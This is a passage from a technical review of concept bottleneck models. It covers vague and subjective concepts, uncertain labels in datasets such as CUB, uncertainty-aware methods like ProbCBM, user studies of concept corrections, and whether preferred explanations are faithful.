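Inspecting prototypes can take as much work as labelling. The PGCM for CUB had 350 prototypes, so with the usual 112 concepts its table has 39,200 entries, while VH-CBM used about 38,000 labels on the same dataset. Checking only the concepts marked as present, as a person normally would, is much quicker but overlooks concepts wrongly marked as absent.

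For a developer with few labels, VH-CBM has the strongest evidence of improving concept accuracy. A PGCM makes more sense when labels already exist but may contain systematic errors, and the images divide into parts that people can recognise. Then, deleting one bad prototype can correct an error that would otherwise recur in thousands of predictions.

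## How vague and subjective concepts affect labels and scores

Human labels can correct a model's concepts only if each label has a right answer. Most people would agree on whether a bird in full view has a striped chest, but they may disagree on whether a face in CelebA has "big lips" or whether an email creates "time pressure". Two careful people can answer those last two questions differently without either being mistaken.

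Labels can be unclear for at least four reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Reason for doubt | Example | What would settle the label |
|---|---|---|
| the concept is a matter of degree | "big lips" in CelebA | an agreed scale or cut-off |
| people judge it differently | "attractive" in CelebA, "time pressure" in an email | a decision about whose judgement counts |
| the concept is clear but hidden | the striped chest of a bird seen from behind | another photograph |
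| the phrase describes nothing visible | "fast" in AwA2 | a source other than the photograph |

Developers can remove phrases that don't describe anything visible. *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) dropped 40 of AwA2's 85 attributes, including "fast" and "slow", for this reason.

The other three are harder to handle, and one vocabulary can contain several of them. Bogani and colleagues' second CBM separates fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, using concepts that include "time pressure" and "reply request". A reply request is usually plain from an email's text, while "time pressure" depends more on the reader.

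Vagueness is also different from leakage. "Bald" and "big lips" were the two concepts that leaked most in the standard CBM for CelebA, although people would probably disagree far less often about who is bald than about who has big lips.

### Two meanings of a score of 0.6

Knab and colleagues write that middle scores capture "uncertainty or partial presence", which are two different things. Two photographs of sparrows could both score 0.6 for "striped chest". In one, a branch hides the chest, and the score is 0.6 because 60% of birds that otherwise look like this one have stripes. In the other, the chest is in full view and its stripes are faint, at 0.6 on a scale from plain to bold. A clearer photograph would move the first score to 0 or 1 but leave the second at 0.6.

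Common ways of producing a concept value blur this difference:

| Method | Hidden chest, 60% chance of stripes | Faint stripes in full view |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.5 | "yes", which is wrong for 40% of such birds | "yes", which is right only if people count stripes this faint |
| Average of ten yes/no answers | 1.0 if everyone gives the likelier answer, about 0.6 if six happen to guess "yes" | 0.6 if six people count stripes this faint |
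| Cosine similarity | perhaps 0.26 | perhaps 0.26 |

The similarity of 0.26 is neither the probability that the concept applies nor the degree to which it applies, and it may be high only because the bird resembles a striped species. Developers can convert similarities to probabilities by fitting them to people's yes/no labels. Each probability then estimates how often those people would answer "yes", whatever their reasons.

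The two meanings can require different predictions. Suppose a label predictor gives "striped chest" a weight of 10, has a constant of −8, and predicts Savannah sparrow when the total is positive. With stripes, the total is 2, which gives a Savannah sparrow probability of 88%. Without them, the total is −8 and the probability is almost 0%. A 60% chance of stripes should therefore give a probability of about 53%, but putting 0.6 directly into the label predictor gives a total of −2 and a probability of only 12%.

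That 12% could be right for the bird with faint stripes if the label predictor was trained on graded labels. The hard CBM of Havasi and colleagues draws many yes/no answers and averages the resulting predictions, so it would give 53% for both birds. This method handles the hidden chest correctly but treats faint stripes as a 60% chance of definite stripes.

Ordinary training doesn't record which meaning applies. If every photograph of a certain kind has the label 0.6, the concept loss for a score $s$ is

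$$-0.6 \log s - 0.4 \log(1 - s)$$

The average loss is the same if 60% of those photographs are labeled 1 and the rest 0. In both cases, it is lowest at $s = 0.6$, so the model learns the same score from faint stripes as from uncertain ones.

### How CUB got its labels

Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took CUB's 312 attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and arranged them into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. They warned that attribute labels are open to more "annotation error and user subjectivity" than species names. For each photograph, five crowdworkers marked the position of each body part, but only one answered the attribute questions.

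The workers also rated their certainty in each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The data include these ratings, according to the README for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. A separate file gives the percentage of the time that people judged each attribute to be present in each species.

The majority vote that Koh and colleagues introduced discards both kinds of information. If workers saw a striped chest in 55% of one species' photographs and 45% of another's, every bird of the first species gets a 1 and every bird of the second gets a 0. Keeping the percentages would preserve the similarity between the two species, but we still couldn't infer from 55% how bold the stripes are. The figure could reflect hidden chests, differences between males and females, or workers who use "striped" differently.

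The vote also leads to contradictory values for hidden parts. CUB records which parts are visible, but Koh and colleagues did not use this information in training, so a Savannah sparrow seen from behind is still labelled as having a striped chest. When they simulated interventions, they set every hidden concept to 0, so the same chest counted as striped in training but unstriped during an intervention. Knab and colleagues note more generally that a zero can mean weak evidence, definite absence or an unknown value.

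Grading knee x-rays reliably can take a lot of work. Two radiologists graded the narrowing of the joint space in each x-ray, and a third helped settle some of their disagreements. A single reader graded the other concepts, most of them only for patients with signs of arthritis. For those concepts, the dataset Koh and colleagues used records a 0 for everyone else.

Even the expert grades weren't always comparable between patients. Some included fractions, such as 1.2, to record how a patient's knee changed over time. A 1.2 for one patient did not mean a worse knee than a 1.0 for another, so Koh and colleagues dropped the fractions.

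### Letting people express uncertainty

Intervention experiments usually assume that the person making the correction is certain and right. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, instead let people enter a value between 0 and 1, defined as the probability that the concept is present. They tested CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector.

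The first test by Collins and colleagues used sets of ten handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the task was to count the 1s. To add what they call uncertainty, they blended each digit with one of the other kind and used the proportions as the label. A label of 0.7 meant an image that was 70% a 1 and 30% a 0. Because the label gives the exact contents of the image, the test is about partial presence rather than uncertainty.

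Models trained on labels without uncertainty gained much less from corrections when the corrected values were even slightly uncertain. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, even when the training and test labels differed in how uncertain they were. Too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

Collins and colleagues also used a dataset of chest x-rays in which about 5% of the concept labels are "uncertain". An "uncertain" label can mean either that a person was unsure or that the process of extracting the labels was unreliable, and the data don't show which. Corrections worked less well when the researchers entered uncertain concepts as 0, because the model then couldn't distinguish them from absent ones.

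CUB's certainty ratings raise the same problem, since nobody knows what probability a worker meant by "probably". The choice of probability sometimes dramatically changed the accuracy after corrections. Nobody knows which options the worker doubted, either. Suppose a worker says a belly is "probably" red, and "probably" is read as 0.7. If the doubt covers all 15 colours, red gets 0.7 and each of the other 14 gets 0.3, so the probabilities for one belly add up to 4.9. If the worker was hesitating only between red and rufous, red gets 0.7, rufous gets 0.3 and the rest get 0. Collins and colleagues found that assuming the broader kind of doubt could make corrections much less effective.

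Corrections worked much better with labels averaged over a species than with one worker's answers for the photograph. Averaging removes individual mistakes, but it also gives the model information about the species that isn't in the photograph. The better results therefore don't show that averaged labels describe the photograph better.

To get more detailed answers, Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people choose the plausible options and drag a bar to show how likely each one is. They asked 89 people to label all 28 attribute groups for two photographs each, which produced 4,984 sets of ratings, called CUB-S. About half were photographs that both kinds of model had misclassified.

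Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate overall, partly because of the many correct zeros for rare colours such as purple. On average, people set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. They often chose 0 or 100. They also often chose 50, probably because the bars started there.

Some of the ratings may not be probabilities. If only one option in a group can be right, the ratings for that group should add up to about 100, and for eye colour they nearly always did. The totals for the colour of the upperparts varied more, and Collins and colleagues point out that several colours can be correct for the same bird. Someone who gives brown 60 and white 40 may be unsure which colour is right, or may be describing a back that is mostly brown with some white.

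Models had trouble using these ratings in corrections, even after training on uncertain labels. Some ratings corrected a wrong species prediction, and others made a right one wrong. The results show that models need training on the kind of graded values that people will enter. The experiments didn't separate probabilities from degrees, so they leave open which of the two those values should represent.

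### Reporting uncertainty as a second number

A model can report its uncertainty separately from the concept score. Kim and colleagues' ProbCBM represents each concept in an image by a normal distribution, which we can picture as a cloud of points. It also learns two anchor points, $z^+$ for "present" and $z^-$ for "absent". A point $z$ in the cloud gives the probability

$$p(c = 1 \mid z) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(a\,(\lVert z - z^-\rVert - \lVert z - z^+\rVert)\big)$$

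where $a$ is a learned positive number, so the probability rises as the point gets closer to $z^+$. The concept's probability is the average over points drawn from the cloud. Its uncertainty is the size of the cloud, measured by the geometric mean of its variances.

In a one-dimensional version with anchors at −1 and 1 and $a = 1$, a narrow cloud centred at 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a wide cloud centred at 0.38 with a standard deviation of 1 both give a probability of 0.60. The narrow cloud has an uncertainty of 0.01 and could represent faint stripes in full view. The wide cloud has an uncertainty of 1 and could represent a hidden chest.

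However, ProbCBM is not trained to use the two numbers this way. Kim and colleagues trained it on the species-wide labels, which give faint and bold stripes the same value. The uncertainty can still reflect missing evidence, because a penalty in the training loss keeps the clouds from shrinking to points.

The tests of ProbCBM mostly concern missing evidence. Covering a square in the middle of each CUB photograph raised ProbCBM's uncertainty for a larger share of photographs than it did for an ordinary CBM or a CEM. In examples for the concept "buff leg colour", a bird with buff legs landed near the "present" anchor and one with red legs landed near the "absent" anchor. Two birds with hidden legs landed between the anchors and had larger clouds.

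Predictions with higher uncertainty were less accurate, and correcting the most uncertain concepts first improved species accuracy faster than correcting concepts in random order. However, a correction sets a concept's uncertainty to zero, so the model still treats the person's answer as certain.

ProbCBM did this without losing accuracy. It predicted 95.6% of concepts correctly, the same as an ordinary CBM, and 71.8% of species, compared with the CBM's 70.8%. A CEM predicted more species correctly (75.9%), but its uncertainty indicated missing evidence less reliably.

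*Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* doesn't settle how reliable these uncertainties are. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows randomly chosen photographs in which ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see, while the paper's own method gave higher values. That method calculates uncertainty as $c(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the concept score. A score of 0.6 gives an uncertainty of 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, so a model that correctly scored faint stripes at 0.6 would seem almost completely unsure.

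ProbCBM also requires training a new model, so developers can't apply its estimate directly to CLIP's similarity scores, as *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) points out.

*ReCBM* (2026) obtains the probability and the uncertainty from a Beta distribution. In the usual form of this approach, the distribution's two parameters act like amounts of evidence for and against the concept. The probability is the share of evidence in favour, and the uncertainty is 2 divided by the total evidence. For example, evidence of 3 for and 2 against gives a probability of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4, while 60 for and 40 against gives the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.02.

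*ReCBM* then uses related concepts to revise the uncertain ones. If a bird's chest is hidden, a visible yellow eyebrow could raise the score for "striped chest". *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz et al., 2024) also models the relations between concepts, so that correcting one concept changes those correlated with it, and tests this on several kinds of concepts, including ones inferred by CLIP. Such methods may give a better estimate of what the bird looks like, but a user who checks the photograph still won't see any stripes.

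For concepts labelled by a language model, *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates each label's reliability from three properties: how specific the concept is to the image's true class, how well the selected concepts cover the candidates, and how little they repeat one another. None of these measures whether people would agree with the label, so "attractive" could count as reliable if it helped to identify a class, however much people disagreed about it.

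Knab and colleagues note that researchers have yet to compare the various uncertainty methods systematically, including how well calibrated they are.

### Whether a fuzzy concept has a shared meaning

Better uncertainty estimates don't help if a concept has no single meaning to estimate. The definition of alignment by Marconato and colleagues allows for this, because it ties a name to a person's concept, and people's concepts can differ. A score that matches what one reader means by "time pressure" may not match what another means. But people talk about time pressure and big lips without much trouble, which suggests that a graded label could capture most of what their meanings have in common.

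The right view depends on whether people would rank the examples in the same order. The table shows made-up answers from two groups of three people about whether each of two emails creates time pressure.

| Group | Email | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Share answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | A | yes | yes | no | 67% |
| Same order | B | yes | no | no | 33% |
| Different orders | A | yes | yes | no | 67% |
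| Different orders | B | no | no | yes | 33% |

In the group with the same order, all three people's answers fit the view that A creates more pressure than B, and only their cut-offs differ. The definition of alignment requires a score to rise or fall steadily with its factor but doesn't specify a cut-off, so one graded score could match all three people's concepts.

In the other group, Person 3 sees pressure only in B, perhaps because this person reacts to an urgent tone and the others to a stated deadline. A score that ranks A above B misrepresents Person 3's judgment, and this can't be seen from the average because it is the same in both groups. Developers could split the concept into "urgent tone" and "stated deadline", which people may find easier to agree on.

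Telling these cases apart requires answers from several people about the same set of examples. CUB has only one worker's attribute answers for each photograph, and each person in CUB-S rated only two photographs, so neither dataset can show much about whether people would rank the birds in the same order.

Disagreement also limits what concept accuracy can measure. If 60% of people would call each face in a group attractive and the dataset records one person's answer per face, even the best yes/no prediction will match the recorded answers only 60% of the time. A VLM that contradicts the recorded answer counts as wrong, although many people would agree with it. Leakage measures have a similar problem, since they would count accurate information about lip size as leakage if it helped to predict gender.

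A model can predict labels well from concepts that people may not agree on, so high label accuracy doesn't show that people agree on the concepts. Bogani and colleagues' email model, which used partly subjective concepts, classified 92.3% of test emails correctly. Their sparrow model reached 81.4%, though the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

The measurements are most informative about hidden concepts. ProbCBM's uncertainty about these rises when evidence disappears, and a second photograph could reveal the answer. For matters of degree, Collins and colleagues' experiments with blended digits suggest that models can learn to use graded values, but a formula fixed the scale of those values in advance. For personal judgements such as "attractive" and "time pressure", these experiments do not show whether there is a shared meaning for a model to learn.

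## How people use concept explanations when concepts are clear or vague

If two readers mean different things by "time pressure", an explanation that uses the term may mislead one of them. How much this matters in practice depends on how people use concept explanations, which few experiments have studied with CBMs.

### How many concepts people can handle

For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues recruited 125 people online to use explanations of a model that identifies scenes, such as bedrooms. Each person saw 10 images and ticked which concepts on a list were present. The weights of the ticked concepts then gave scores for four possible scenes. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth group saw example images of each scene instead of a list.

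| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in the image that people ticked. For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the scene with the highest score matched the model's answer. The researchers used only images for which correct ticks would have led to that answer, so all the errors in those three rows came from people misjudging concepts. The concepts were mostly everyday objects, but even with the shortest list, people missed more than a quarter of those in the image.

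After seeing how often explanations of each length matched the model, participants also chose the length they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32, based mainly on these preferences. Participants were already worse at recognizing concepts when lists reached 16, and longer lists hardly changed how well they predicted the model's answer.

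The explanations came from a linear model fitted to imitate the scene classifier, but a CBM with a linear label predictor produces explanations of the same form. Many CBMs use far more concepts than the limit, such as LaBo, which uses 10,000 for CUB.

### Corrections by doctors and card players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let people change a CBM's concepts while working on a task. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed 10 photographs as melanoma, a skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer and its scores for 22 clinical concepts, and could change any score with a slider. In a separate study, 104 people without special expertise played Blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total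 value of the player's cards.

The changes usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's answers. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues infer that the models relied on different concepts from the ones people corrected. The exception was a Blackjack model that was trained partly on cards of a different design and made more concept errors. Corrections improved its answers or left them as accurate as before.

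Seeing the concepts helped the Blackjack players. With the more accurate model, they chose the best move 91.0% of the time when they saw its concepts and 84.6% when they saw only its suggestion. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The combined difference was significant ($p = 0.042$), though each group had only 13 people. Players who changed concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who could have changed them but didn't.

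The study is weaker evidence that people trusted the models too much. On photographs where the doctors changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of all the photographs. But people are more likely to leave the concepts alone when the answer looks right, so the model may have been right on more than 70% of the photographs where the doctors changed nothing.

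### Four levels of support

Bogani and colleagues ran much larger experiments and included people who had no help from a model. In the final samples, 363 people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and 342 classified photographs of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. They expected emails to be familiar to participants but some of the email concepts to be subjective. The sparrows were unfamiliar, but their concepts were visible features such as a striped chest.

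Two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in every item, and their agreement is a direct measure of how clear the concepts were. They agreed on 90% of the sparrow labels and 74% of the email labels. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, two people guessing would agree half the time, so 74% is about midway between guessing and full agreement.

The experiments assigned each person to one of four conditions:

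- no support
- the model's answer only
- the answer and six concept boxes, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't
- the same display, with boxes that people could click to switch a concept on or off

Three of the six concepts pointed to each class. Everyone classified 10 items, and the model was right about eight of them. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct, but the five most accurate people in each condition received a £5 bonus.

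The boxes simplified the model's concept scores, which ran from −1 to 1. The same pattern of blue and grey boxes could lead to different answers because the underlying scores differed. Clicking a box replaced its score with the opposite extreme, and clicking again restored the original value. Someone who agreed with a weakly detected "striped chest" therefore could not raise its score to 1.

### Accuracy with and without concepts

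| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| answer only | 81% | 79% |
| answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, with no significant difference between them. With sparrows, only the two concept conditions were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the answer alone. The experiment therefore does not show that clear concepts helped more than a bare answer.

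The emails that the model got wrong are more informative, because an explanation is most useful when it helps people notice an error. On these emails, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer ($p = 0.047$). The partly subjective concepts seem to have helped people reject wrong answers. People who could also change the concepts showed no significant gain on these emails.

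The sparrow concepts did not protect people from the model's errors in this way. Judging from the published averages, people who saw fixed concepts were right about half the time on the birds the model got wrong, compared with about 69% for people with no support. This difference was not quite statistically significant ($p = 0.058$). When the model was right, people who saw fixed concepts answered correctly 90% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw only the model's answer, but that difference was not significant either.

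The sparrow concepts may have helped people by teaching them to identify the birds rather than by explaining the model. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species beforehand, but people in the concept conditions also received a description of each feature, a picture showing where to look for it, and the species it indicated. This information would help anyone identify an unfamiliar bird, even without the model. The email instructions also listed the features, but most people already have some idea of what a fraudulent email looks like.

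### Which concepts people corrected

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| wrongly detected concepts that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| correctly detected concepts that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| accuracy on items where people changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| accuracy on items where they changed nothing | 83% | 79% |
| people who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones in both tasks. They distinguished the two better with sparrows, as we would expect if the email concepts were vaguer. Vague concepts would also make the 9% hard to interpret, because language models supplied the email dataset's concept labels, and someone who switched off a "correct" concept may have read the email differently. Even with sparrows, people left two thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged.

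Changing a concept was associated with higher accuracy for sparrows ($p < 0.001$) but not for emails ($p = 0.248$). Concept vagueness could explain this difference, but so could the label predictors. The email label predictor was 92.3% accurate with predicted concepts and 93% accurate with the dataset's own concept labels, so correcting every concept to match those labels would have barely improved accuracy on average, however clear the concepts were. For sparrows, using the dataset's labels raised the label predictor's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%, because the researchers had chosen six concepts whose labels all differ between the two species.

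Bogani and colleagues also compared groups after excluding people who never clicked a box. In the sparrow study, this raised accuracy with changeable concepts to 86%, significantly above the 79% with the answer alone ($p = 0.049$). They acknowledge that people who click may be more motivated, but argue that motivation can't explain much because the same exclusion didn't improve accuracy as much with emails.

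Their detailed results give that argument too little support. The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with changeable concepts to the odds with no support. Leaving out the people who never clicked raised it from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for sparrows, increases of 24% and 36%. The increase for emails was not much smaller than the one for sparrows, though it didn't produce a significant difference from the answer alone. Motivation could explain a good part of both increases.

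### Whether vague concepts reduce trust

Based on these results, Bogani and colleagues advise developers to use concepts that are as objective and easy to understand as possible. They write that fuzzy concepts may obscure the reasons behind the model's answers and so reduce trust. The advice is sensible, but the experiments don't establish that fuzzy concepts have either effect.

On trust, the two studies look much alike. People rated eight statements about the model on a seven-point scale, and the overall score did not differ significantly between the three kinds of support for emails ($p = 0.187$) or sparrows ($p = 0.076$). One statement did produce a difference, but only after the researchers left out people who never changed a concept. It said that the system performs the task better than a novice. Here are the median ratings:

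| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| answer only | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| changeable concepts, people who used them | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The rating was lower in both studies, and the median fell further for sparrows, where the concepts were clear, so vagueness doesn't explain the drop well. People who inspect concepts closely may notice more of the model's mistakes, or people who already doubt a model may be more likely to test it.

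In an exploratory analysis, Bogani and colleagues looked at whether wrongly detected concepts made people reject correct answers. With fixed concepts, each extra error multiplied the odds of a correct response by 0.72, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Only the difference in trend between fixed and changeable concepts was significant ($p = 0.042$). They ran the analysis only on sparrows because the email labels were too unreliable, so the analysis can't show how vague concepts affect trust.

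The email result counts against the claim that vague concepts obscure the model's reasons. People who saw fixed concepts had a significant advantage in cases where the model was wrong only with the partly subjective vocabulary.

### Other differences between the two studies

The studies differ in much more than the clarity of their concepts. One uses the text of emails and the other uses photographs of sparrows. People gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their answers about emails, compared with 12% for sparrows. The studies tested each level of clarity on only one task, so they can't separate the effect of clarity from the effects of other differences between the tasks.

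Even within the email vocabulary, the effect of clarity is hard to separate from the effect of how well the model detected each concept. The model found only 24% of the emails with a "reply request" and 7% of those with "attachment interaction", two of the most concrete concepts. Both were rare, though, so by the dataset's labels the model was wrong about them in only about 3% and 6% of the 1,000 test emails, compared with about 10% each for the vaguer "time pressure" and "problem alert". If people distrusted the vaguer concepts more, the model's more frequent errors on them could be the reason.

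The sparrow concepts had a different fault. A concept's name could be clear to participants but not match what the model had learned. Bogani and colleagues renamed CUB's "brown crown" to "crested head" and "buff nape" to "warm-coloured eyebrow" to make them easier to understand. The instructions defined a crest as a small tuft or raised group of feathers, so a participant who saw no tuft and switched "crested head" off was overwriting a score that the model had learned from labels for crown colour.

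The researchers also excluded more people from the sparrow study (38%) than from the email study (9%), mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed a check in the sparrow study, 130 were in the no-support group. Those who remained in that group may have been unusually careful, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was. The results did not change when the researchers analyzed only the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned entirely at random, but this doesn't remove the problem because the exclusions came after the assignment.

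### An experiment that would isolate vagueness

A better test would give everyone the same emails and the same model answers, and vary only how clear the concepts are. One group might see "time pressure" and "operational tone", and another "states a deadline" and "mentions an order number". The design would need these controls:

1. Several people label every concept in the same set of emails beforehand, to confirm that they agree more about the clear concepts.
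2. The researchers pair each vague concept with a clear one that has the same weight in the label predictor and that the model detects equally well.
3. Everyone receives the same advice about how to recognise fraud, including people who see only the answer or no support.
4. Within each vocabulary, chance decides who sees fixed concepts and who can change them.

The main test is whether showing concepts alongside the model's answer helps people more when the concepts are clear, especially on items the model gets wrong. If vague concepts obscure the model's reasons, people who see them should also be worse at predicting its answer to a new email. Repeating the experiment with an unfamiliar task would show whether familiarity changes the result.

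Matching the vocabularies would be difficult because clear concepts are often easier for a model to detect. A simpler experiment would keep the model and the concept names the same and change only the definitions. Some people would see only the words "time pressure", while others would also read that it means a stated deadline. This would show whether a shared definition helps, if the researchers also check which definition the score fits better.

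Bogani and colleagues have published their data, so an even easier check is possible now. Their email vocabulary includes both vague and fairly concrete concepts, and comparing how often people corrected each kind could show whether they treat them differently. The comparison would have to account for how often the model misses each concept.

### Which explanations people prefer

CBX-Bench, the benchmark that uses multimodal models to rate explanations, began with a study of which explanations people prefer. Karadag and colleagues took 100 images each from CUB, ImageNet-100 and Places365, and compared the explanations of three CBMs in pairs. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons, for a total of 2,700 judgements. The participants, mostly students, saw the image, its true class, both models' answers and up to five concepts behind each answer. They could choose either explanation or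 call the two equally good or equally bad.

| Agreement | Share of comparisons | If people had clicked at random |
|---|---|---|
| all three agreed | 31.4% | 15.6% |
| two of three agreed | 56.4% | 65.6% |
| no two agreed | 12.1% | 18.8% |

The last column assumes that people were equally likely to press each of the four buttons. It counts both kinds of tie as the same answer, as the study did. People agreed only somewhat more often than they would by chance, so their preferences between explanations are a noisy standard for models to match.

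The judging models' 70.7% agreement with people covers only clear preferences. With ties included, agreement fell to 56.9%, against a chance level of 34.9%. Karadag and colleagues report 83.3% agreement on images where the human judges were unanimous, but the published percentages suggest this was only 20 matches in 24 comparisons, on eight images. They also used the same human preferences to choose the rating scale and the method for combining the judges, and didn't test those choices on new preferences. The alternatives they tried for the combined scores reached 67.3%, so choosing this way probably inflated the result only slightly.

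The models rated each explanation separately instead of comparing two directly, which avoids order effects. In direct comparisons, swapping the order of the explanations changed the preferred one in 17.2% to 33.2% of cases, depending on the judge.

The resulting rankings differ from the accuracy rankings. The table shows the results for CUB. CBM-Suite comes from Tapli and colleagues' work on non-linear CBMs. V2C-CBM (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds its vocabulary without a language model, using common words and short phrases that CLIP matches to images.

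| Model | Explanation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% |

The two most accurate models ranked third and last for their explanations. On Places365, the three models tested had nearly equal explanation scores, from 0.58 to 0.60, so their order means little with only 100 images.

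The benchmark's comparison with accuracy on ImageNet-100 is unreliable. The 84.1% it lists for V2C-CBM is the figure He and colleagues published for the full ImageNet dataset, which has 1,000 categories. Its figure for Label-free CBM also matches that model's published result on full ImageNet.

### Why a preferred explanation can be unfaithful

A faithful explanation gives what the prediction depended on. The people in the CBX-Bench study, like the judging models, could not check whether an explanation was faithful.

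Suppose two CBMs both classify a striped bird in tall grass as a Savannah sparrow, and both rely mainly on the grass. In one model, the grass affects a score named "striped chest", so the explanation is "striped chest 70%, yellow eyebrow 30%". The other model has a separate concept for grass, so its explanation is "tall grass 70%, striped chest 30%". Most people would probably prefer the explanation that mentions only the bird, but that explanation is false and hides the model's reliance on grass, a fault that the other explanation would let a developer find.

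The benchmark's presentation of explanations can hide another kind of unfaithfulness, because Karadag and colleagues rescale the five largest contributions to add up to 100%. In the LaBo explanation that Srivastava and colleagues examined, the top five concepts supplied about 0.2% of the total. After rescaling, that explanation would look as complete as one from a model that used only five concepts.

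The judging models' instructions define faithfulness as whether the weights "reflect plausible discriminative importance", which a judge can assess from general knowledge about birds. Karadag and colleagues caution that a top ranking does not prove an explanation is fully faithful. Their scores are better read as measuring how convincing an explanation looks for a given image.

Research on other kinds of explanation also finds that an explanation can look right without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested methods for training image models to base their answers on the intended part of the picture. Some methods made explanations more plausible but improved their fidelity less consistently. Another made models more robust to misleading shortcuts but reduced fidelity. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that language models'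 explanations of their own answers can also be convincing without being faithful, which can make wrong answers harder to spot.

Convincing explanations can also change people's minds without making them more accurate. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people first gave their own answer and then saw an AI system's suggestion. When the two differed, people without AI experience who read a text explanation switched to the suggestion 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% if it was wrong. People with AI experience were more selective, switching 51.1% of the time if it was right and 36.9% if it was wrong.

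*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing people the answer first and then the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. It stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation, although their confidence rose.

Neither experiment used a CBM, and Bogani and colleagues' email study shows that concepts can help people resist a wrong answer. But a vague concept might do well in a preference study just because it is hard to disprove. It is harder to be sure that an email lacks an "operational tone" than that a bird has no stripes. CBX-Bench doesn't report whether its judges favoured concepts that are hard to disprove.
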